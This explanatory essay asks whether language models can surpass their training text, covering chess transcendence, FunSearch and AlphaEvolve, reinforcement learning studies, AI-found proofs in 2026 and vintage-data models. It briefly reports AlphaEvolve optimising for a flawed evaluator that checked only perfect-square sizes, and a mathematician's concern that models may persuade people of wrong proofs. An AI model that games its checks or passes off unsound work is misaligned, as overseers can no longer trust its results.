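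A larger network didn't guarantee better navigation either. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower model passed 78 per cent of detour tests, while the much wider one they had studied in detail passed 63 per cent, although both had an accurate map.

Models can also learn part of a structure before they learn the rest. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that some models, when trained further to draw the Othello board, got squares wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves. They had learned enough of the board for the original task. Beckmann and colleagues found that a taxi model, early in training, grouped intersections by their legal turns and only later learned to tell them apart. A patchwork of rules may therefore be an early version of a map, provided that predicting the training data well requires a more complete one.

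### From small models to the largest

The small models show that learning to predict can produce an accurate internal map, but excellent predictions don't guarantee one. We can't use these models to estimate how often the largest models learn such maps, because the largest models learn from a much wider range of material. The orbit model had only lists of positions, while a large language model trains on physics textbooks and thousands of worked problems. The language model therefore doesn't need to discover Newton's law for itself, though it may still fail to use the law when solving a problem.

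Some evidence of this problem in large models comes from GPT-4. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave it puzzles about where three people were sitting, and it solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

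Larger models may also share more knowledge between tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that worked in several languages, and these were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Something the model learns from French text can then help it in English, which is closer to having one general rule than a separate rule for each case.

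Researchers testing whether a large model can find a law need to use a law the model can't have read about. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built DiscoverPhysics, a test with 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours, including some with altered forms of gravity. The model interacts with each world to find its laws, whereas the orbit model only received a fixed set of observations.

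*Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of both the taxi and the orbit studies, still doubts that AI models can infer general laws from sparse data. He suggests judging their theories by simplicity and by how much they explain, as well as by the accuracy of their predictions. But he called an AI's May 2026 refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, because the model had introduced small new abstractions instead of searching through every possibility.

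## How can a model go beyond the people whose text it learned from?

A model that predicted human writing perfectly would make human mistakes as often as people do. It can still yield better answers than its sources would have given, because its output can average out individual writers' mistakes, or a program can check many of its guesses. Developers can also train the model further on the guesses that pass.

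### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three chess players each choose correctly between two moves 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If three players are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them. A vote among 101 such players would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help if the players all go wrong in the same positions, and if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a vote among three is right only about 35 per cent of the time.

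A model trained on their games can produce the same effect without a vote. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the rest are split among ten different blunders. The model learns to assign a probability of about 0.4 to the best move and a much lower one to each blunder. At an ordinary temperature it blunders as often as the players did, but at a temperature close to zero it nearly always picks the best move.

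Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on chess games written out as text, using only games by players below a certain rating. They rated each model by its results in 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent of the points in their games. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in which the lower temperature prevented a serious mistake.

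The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, which leaves fewer individual errors to average out. They also point out that their results show a model removing errors, not finding solutions that no expert could find. A move that hardly anyone plays can't win a vote, and if most writers share a misconception, it will be the most probable answer.

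### Checking many guesses

A rare correct answer can still be useful if a verifier can recognize it. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 63 per cent of the time, and 5,000 attempts will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. A verifier can then pick out the correct answer, so the model and verifier together will almost always solve the problem within 5,000 attempts.

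This works only if p isn't too small. A computer choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about one chance in 10^470 of producing a particular program of 100 tokens. Learning from human code makes a working program likely enough to appear within a practical number of attempts. The verifier also has to be strict. If one attempt in 1,000 is good and the verifier wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad answers, about ten bad answers will pass for every good one.

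Google DeepMind used this approach in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It works like this:

1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed solution, and a simple program to start from.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and asks a language model to write an improved version.
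3. It runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, about a million times in all.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Periodically, it replaces the worst half of the populations with copies of the best programs from the others. Laboratory studies of human culture likewise found that culture accumulated more in groups that were only partly connected.

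The best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three possible values for each coordinate, without any three lying on a line. Lines that wrap around the edges also count. In two dimensions, the answer is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512. The language model's weights didn't change during the search, so it remained an ordinary predictor of code.

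Arthur and Polak's circuit program also kept whatever passed its tests, but it made its changes at random. A language model suggests changes that resemble what a programmer might try, so it wastes far fewer attempts.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands of attempts and can edit programs hundreds of lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) used it to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Unlike other methods that take fewer than 49, it extends to larger matrices. A computer can divide a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat each block as a single number, and repeat the process within the blocks, so the saving grows with the size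 of the matrix.

The language models made a series of 15 changes to a standard program that searches for such methods numerically, and the improved program found the one with 48 multiplications. The evaluator rounded the program's numbers to whole and half numbers and checked that the result was exact. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) later gave a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

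Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent, though some of the improvements were tiny. On one problem posed by Erdős, for example, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

A search like this finds whatever scores well, which may not be quite what people wanted. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem where the prompt specified a construction that works at every size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for those sizes, sometimes without finding the principle that explained it.

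Someone still has to decide what to score, which Roitblat considers the harder part of problem solving. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't be used on problems that require experiments done by hand.

### Learning from the guesses that pass

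The model in FunSearch is no better at the next problem after a million attempts at the last one. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that successful answers become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model and, without first showing it worked solutions by people, had it answer each question 16 times. A simple program gave each answer a reward, r, mainly for being correct. DeepSeek then calculated the answer's advantage:

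A = (r − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

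The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers became longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve anything new. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With enough attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

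An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Expected share solved in 1 attempt | Expected share solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found that the base models could also solve nearly all the problems their trained models could. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had got right in one set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, made models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason.

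Even random rewards can improve a model, which is another reason to think that some of the ability is already there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that at one stage in the training of OLMo-2, an open model, random rewards raised its average score on school mathematics from 13.5 to about 40 per cent. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of this gain. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned the mathematics from them.

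But the totals in Yue and colleagues' experiments can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of the apparent gains may have been due to chance, because a model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The total can also rise. In Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the share of problems a small model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent after training, although they argue that training only sharpened its existing abilities.

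Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give a clearer example of a new ability. They based programming puzzles on an old computer game about sorting robots, using a programming language they had made up. A model with four billion weights made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family and solved none. This suggests that its average success rate on these puzzles was below about one in 4,000.

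Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model never produced any. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions after about 100 updates. For another 450 or so updates, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. It then suddenly improved and eventually solved nearly all of them. The partial credit played the same role as the simpler circuits on Arthur and Polak's list. In a separate set of tasks about bouncing balls, however, models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar features but mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution.

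In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the share they could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps did increase that share for longer problems, including some with 15 to 20 steps, which the base models could hardly ever solve. This suggests that Yue and colleagues (a different Yue) found no new abilities partly because they tested models on subjects that pretraining had already covered well.

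Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on examples with two linked parts could learn to solve problems with three to five. A model trained on the same skills separately didn't improve at all. The paper acknowledges that earlier work found the opposite, so the result may depend on the task.

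Much of this disagreement depends on how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied a text game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the best choice is to switch tools. When the pretraining games showed this switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key. But with four to eight times as much training on the one-in-232 version, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

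The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups of attempts expected to include at least one successful switch. A run with about 35 of these groups had an even chance of succeeding. If the same threshold applied to a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, with 16 attempts in each group, the model would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. At one success in a million, it would need about 35 million attempts. The threshold varies with the model and the training method, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the number of attempts needed grows as success becomes rarer.

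Training that makes a model find a solution every time gives people an ability they didn't have before, even if the base model would have produced that solution once in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can do by building on rare or partial successes, but the model can't learn from it when no attempt earns any reward. Most of these experiments used small models and far less training than the leading companies can afford, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how much it can achieve.

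### Is the trained model still a next-token predictor?

During reinforcement learning, a model still writes one token at a time, but the training no longer rewards it for matching what a person would write. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which few human authors would do. When DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but the model did slightly worse on its tasks.

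DeepSeek penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 updates, so the model could keep moving further from human text.

FunSearch is different because its language model only predicts code. The system scores the model's suggestions and uses the scores to decide which to keep, which led to a larger cap set than anyone had found before. So a system can discover something new even if sceptics are right that the model inside it only makes predictions.

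These systems show that a language model can return more than what people would probably have written. The sceptic can still argue that prediction alone wouldn't have achieved these results, except those that came from averaging. The searches and the training also needed a way to check whether an answer worked, and at least some attempts good enough to build on. The experiments support both points. They also partly support Byrnes's view that models owe most of their abilities to imitation, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement makes it hard to argue that further training adds little.

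People also supplied the check in every case, whether a scoring program, a set of tests or a list of correct answers. Early toolmakers could see for themselves whether a blow had worked, and Whitworth invented his own check for flatness, but none of these systems had to judge its own results or invent a check. Relying on people for the check matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker can test a proof of a statement nobody has proved before.

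## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

Between May and November 2026, AI models answered several of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. The models couldn't have copied the answers, because nobody had found them before. A computer has checked every step of some of the proofs.

The first result came on 20 May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Paul Erdős about points in a plane. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers (2026) singles out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One was to find a group that isn't sofic, meaning roughly a system of symmetries that shuffles of finite sets can't approximate. The other was about networks in which every point is linked to every other and each link has one of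 k colours. A large enough network of this kind must contain a triangle of a single colour, and the model proved that the size needed grows faster than exponentially with k.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released 712 papers at once on 6 October, according to Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that many people consider the hypothesis the most important problem in mathematics.

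### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance as the unit. In a grid of whole-number points, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Some longer distances occur in even more ways, but they need a larger grid. The best choice gives

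n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians, including Gowers and Sawin, explain the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It starts by treating the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes have factors among these numbers, for instance 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by its mirror image gives

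(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

which lies exactly one unit from zero. Each prime of this kind offers a choice between two mirror-image factors, so using more primes gives many more points at distance 1. But the primes get larger, and so does the grid.

The new proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. In the grid, two ordinary numbers, a and b, specify each point, so the system has degree 2. Algebraists know systems of much higher degree in which a single prime, such as 101, splits into as many factors as the degree. If the degree is 2f, the factors form f mirror-image pairs, which give f separate choices without requiring larger primes. The proof takes the points of such a system that lie in a bounded region of a high-dimensional space, then projects them onto a plane.

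As f grows, there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs one unit apart, up to a factor of two, where A and B are constants and B is larger than A. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which doesn't shrink as f grows. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, this power would be about 1.02.

### What was new, and what people added

Most of the parts were already known. The method for finding many numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had described for another purpose. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable number systems of unlimited degree exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make many primes split in them. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

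Sawin explains why an expert might have given up before finding the counterexample. The natural generalization of Erdős's grid uses one fixed number system, and every such system gives the same rate of growth as the grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had also considered letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Most others were trying to prove the conjecture because Erdős had believed it.

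The model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample. At one point it considered whether the best arrangements might need number systems of very high degree, and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. It produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the explanation.

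People chose the problem, as part of a collection of Erdős's questions, and then checked and improved the model's proof. Sawin noticed that the argument needed only one prime, where the model had used several. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says the original proof was completely valid but that the mathematicians made it significantly better.

Another AI system seems to have found much the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access. Their 22-page draft contains the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew that the problem was solvable, which helps in deciding how long to persist, but the second result still makes it less likely that the first proof was a fluke.

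### A logic problem that was supposed to be hard

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the true-or-false logic problem mentioned earlier. Each condition involves three variables, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cleo stays at home". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method must still take at least

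2^(cn)

steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, doubling the number of variables would roughly square the minimum time.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of permanently ruining the answer, a run of that length would succeed about once in 1.2 million attempts. LeCun's formula, which assumes that errors can't be corrected, therefore can't describe this run, and the model must have been able to repair or abandon its mistakes.

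The method turns the task into one enormous sum over a network of tables. It rewrites the sum as simpler pieces, some of which it adds and others it subtracts, then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. As Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains, each round multiplies the cost per bit by a constant, about 0.7, but also needs a network with the square of the previous number of tables. Ten rounds make the cost per bit about 32 times smaller, but if the first network has four tables, the last needs 4^1,024. The resulting time is, apart from a constant in the exponent,

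2^(n · log log n / √log n)

With logarithms to base 2 and that constant set to 1, the exponent is 66 per cent of n when n is 2^100, and 2 per cent of n when n is 2^1,000,000. This share keeps falling as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But Majdoddin estimates that, even with improvements, the proved bound would beat the best existing methods only for problems with more than 2^8,600,000,000 variables, which no computer could store.

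The result matters because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, and that the new method doesn't solve the travelling salesman problem any faster. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues found that a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 could replace the refuted one. Many of the old conclusions still hold, with slightly smaller exponents.

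### Why retrieval can't explain the answers

A model can appear to solve an open problem by finding a forgotten solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that solved them. A famous problem is much less likely to have a forgotten solution. Noga Alon, another author of the companion paper, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about unit distances.

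Most of the published text also supported the wrong answer. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a two-year-old draft about why experts believed two similar assumptions, on how quickly a computer can find three numbers that add up to zero and how quickly it can find shortest routes. The first reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. Another was "Just my opinion". AI helped to refute both assumptions in October. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have got both wrong, as it would have with unit distances and 3-SAT.

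A model could still have drawn on published methods, and the unit distance proof clearly uses them. The answers therefore rule out copying a solution but not learning from text, which every mathematician does. They also come from systems with extensive further training, so they are weak evidence of what a base model could do.

A model can't have stored the answer to a problem nobody had solved, but its proof may still be wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine authors, warns that looking only at successful cases leaves out all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She thinks it will often be easier for a model to convince people than to find a correct argument.

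A proof checker reduces this danger. In Lean, the most widely used one, the author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, however persuasive it sounds. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example of this strictness. Fortnow once published a short proof without mentioning that a computer could quickly evaluate its formula, because this was so obvious, but proving that fact in Lean is very complicated.

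The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means, so someone has to read the statement. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version of the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement was correct, although its time limit was weaker than the one in the paper. A formal proof may also assume earlier theorems without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two published results. The researchers compared these results with their sources by hand.

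### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

Gowers noticed in August that nearly all the most famous problems solved by AI were solved with counterexamples rather than proofs. He had been relieved in May to learn that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

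The distinction is hard to draw. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. His proof also refutes the claim that for every number there is a larger odd number that isn't such a sum. Logically, he had found a counterexample to that claim, but nobody would describe his work that way. To draw the distinction, Gowers suggests looking at which object the mathematician really has to think about.

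In the companion paper, he proposes measuring difficulty by how much help an expert would need. Suppose the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits, and the expert then needs time t to finish. The difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits mean about 1,000 possibilities and 40 bits about a trillion. For unit distances, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the complete list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances. A model that knows a great deal of mathematics and doesn't get bored would do well on problems with short lists.

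This is a plausible description of the unit distance result, but it has become less convincing as a limit on what models can do. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits it, since the result is a method that was thought not to exist, but proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because that requires ruling out every exception. Gowers also argued in August that if models were better than people at all of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results, and eight weeks later OpenAI released its 712 papers.

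Experts disagree about how original the ideas were. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Mullainathan considers the unit distance result a real conceptual advance. Both can be right, because the model combined known tools in a way that experts had missed or avoided, and Arthur describes most human technology as new combinations of existing parts. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which presents two proofs of another surprising result found using AI, similarly concludes that fairly simple combinations of algebraic techniques can achieve more than people had thought.

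### Who deserves credit?

If a result combines earlier ideas, the people who had those ideas deserve acknowledgement. Wood says the model's unit distance paper didn't properly cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such work, colleagues assume that the author hadn't read it. This excuse doesn't apply to a model, which has in some sense read nearly everything, but it may be impossible to say which papers influenced it.

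Victor Wang, another co-author, raises a question about consent, since Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna put their papers online for other mathematicians and probably did not expect a company to profit from a model that used them. The Navier–Stokes solution led to a heated dispute over how much of it was due to people and how much to AI. De Toffoli and Duede add that many mathematicians think AI companies have ignored the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from June that calls for open science and human authorship.

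Missing citations are a fault in the papers, but they don't mean the model failed to solve the problem. Bardeen and Brattain also depended on earlier work, including Wilson's theory of semiconductors and methods for purifying germanium. The model's reliance on earlier work does weaken any comparison that treats the model as working alone and the human inventor as having centuries of help.

### Proof and understanding

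De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the AI result on the Riemann hypothesis a proof. For most of history, mathematicians had to understand why a theorem was true to prove it, and they could then share that understanding with others. A formal proof can establish that a statement follows from the axioms without giving anyone that understanding. They think mathematicians should count an argument as a proof only if people can understand it.

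This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians should want, but it doesn't change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, or whether a model found a proof of it. People can also check a proof without understanding it. As a student in 1985, Fortnow worked through every step of a difficult manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow writes, "I had nothing." He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

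Some of the AI results have already become easier to understand. The whole unit distance argument takes a few pages for readers who know graduate-level number theory, and Arul Shankar, another co-author, calls it a very "human" proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary 18-page one. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem and formalize their arguments.

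The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. He describes one of his own best results as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, and the solution did far more for his reputation than the definitions had. If Bessis is right, counting solved problems measures only the part of mathematics that is easiest to reward.

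### Choosing problems and building theories

The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI systems can solve hard problems that people have already stated. They provide less evidence about whether those systems can choose worthwhile problems. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, observes that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI work has come from running models on whole lists of problems. Erdős was an ideal source for such lists because he posed thousands of questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says that AI has had its greatest mathematical successes with them.

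Choosing what to work on may even have been the main obstacle. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine mathematicians a month earlier and persuaded them to spend as much time looking for a counterexample as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to do that. Part of this choice came from the model, which looked for a counterexample when most experts believed there wasn't one.

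Writing in May, Litt also pointed out that many mathematicians work on programmes rather than single problems, and that AI had so far had little effect on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, though he expected that to change. Gowers guessed at the same time that models would soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, but the results described here answer questions people had already asked.

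Predictions about what models can't do have often been wrong. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he did not imagine that AI would be finding proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what it will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

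## Could a model that knew only the past invent what came next?

People had already stated the problems that AI solved in 2026, but when Albert Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, nobody had asked for a new theory, because Isaac Newton's worked extremely well. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity. Einstein completed that theory in 1915, so the model couldn't have copied it.

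In May, five researchers published a more formal version, the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit the design of their system, and then a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough.
2. The committee collects the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and the system learns from nothing else.
3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time couldn't solve.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers supply the results of any that people could have done at the time. Otherwise the system may design its own approach, which the testers have to carry out.
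5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The third step is easy to get wrong. For special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, the proposal suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. That question would give away part of the answer, because time dilation is a consequence of the theory and physicists in 1904 weren't trying to explain it.

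### Models that stop at 1900, 1913 and 1930

A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis, with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. He then described physical observations to it and checked whether its replies contained the ideas behind quantum mechanics and relativity.

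One prompt described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in separate packets, or quanta, each with energy

E = h · f

where f is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. According to Zhang, the model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That sounds like Einstein's idea, but it leaves out the link between energy and frequency, which explains why dim violet light can free electrons when bright red light can't. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the model could have found something similar in old books.

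Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. If a closed lift accelerates through empty space, objects a passenger drops seem to fall to the floor, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that nobody inside a small closed room could tell gravity from acceleration, an idea physicists call the equivalence principle. The model sometimes came close to this conclusion, but the prompt had supplied the scene that makes it easy to reach.

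Most of the model's answers failed, and many only imitated the language of old physics texts. Hla was sceptical even of the successes, because he had used modern models in the post-training and they could have passed on some later physics.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model about four times as large, with 13 billion weights. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. The researchers tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from 1991, after reading a few examples in the prompt. They gave it 100 attempts at each problem.

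Talkie's correct programs were all either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That seems generous, because the encoder contains only three plus and minus signs, so a program that flipped one at random would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. Larger vintage models solved slightly more of the problems, which is more interesting because they had practically no code to learn from except the examples.

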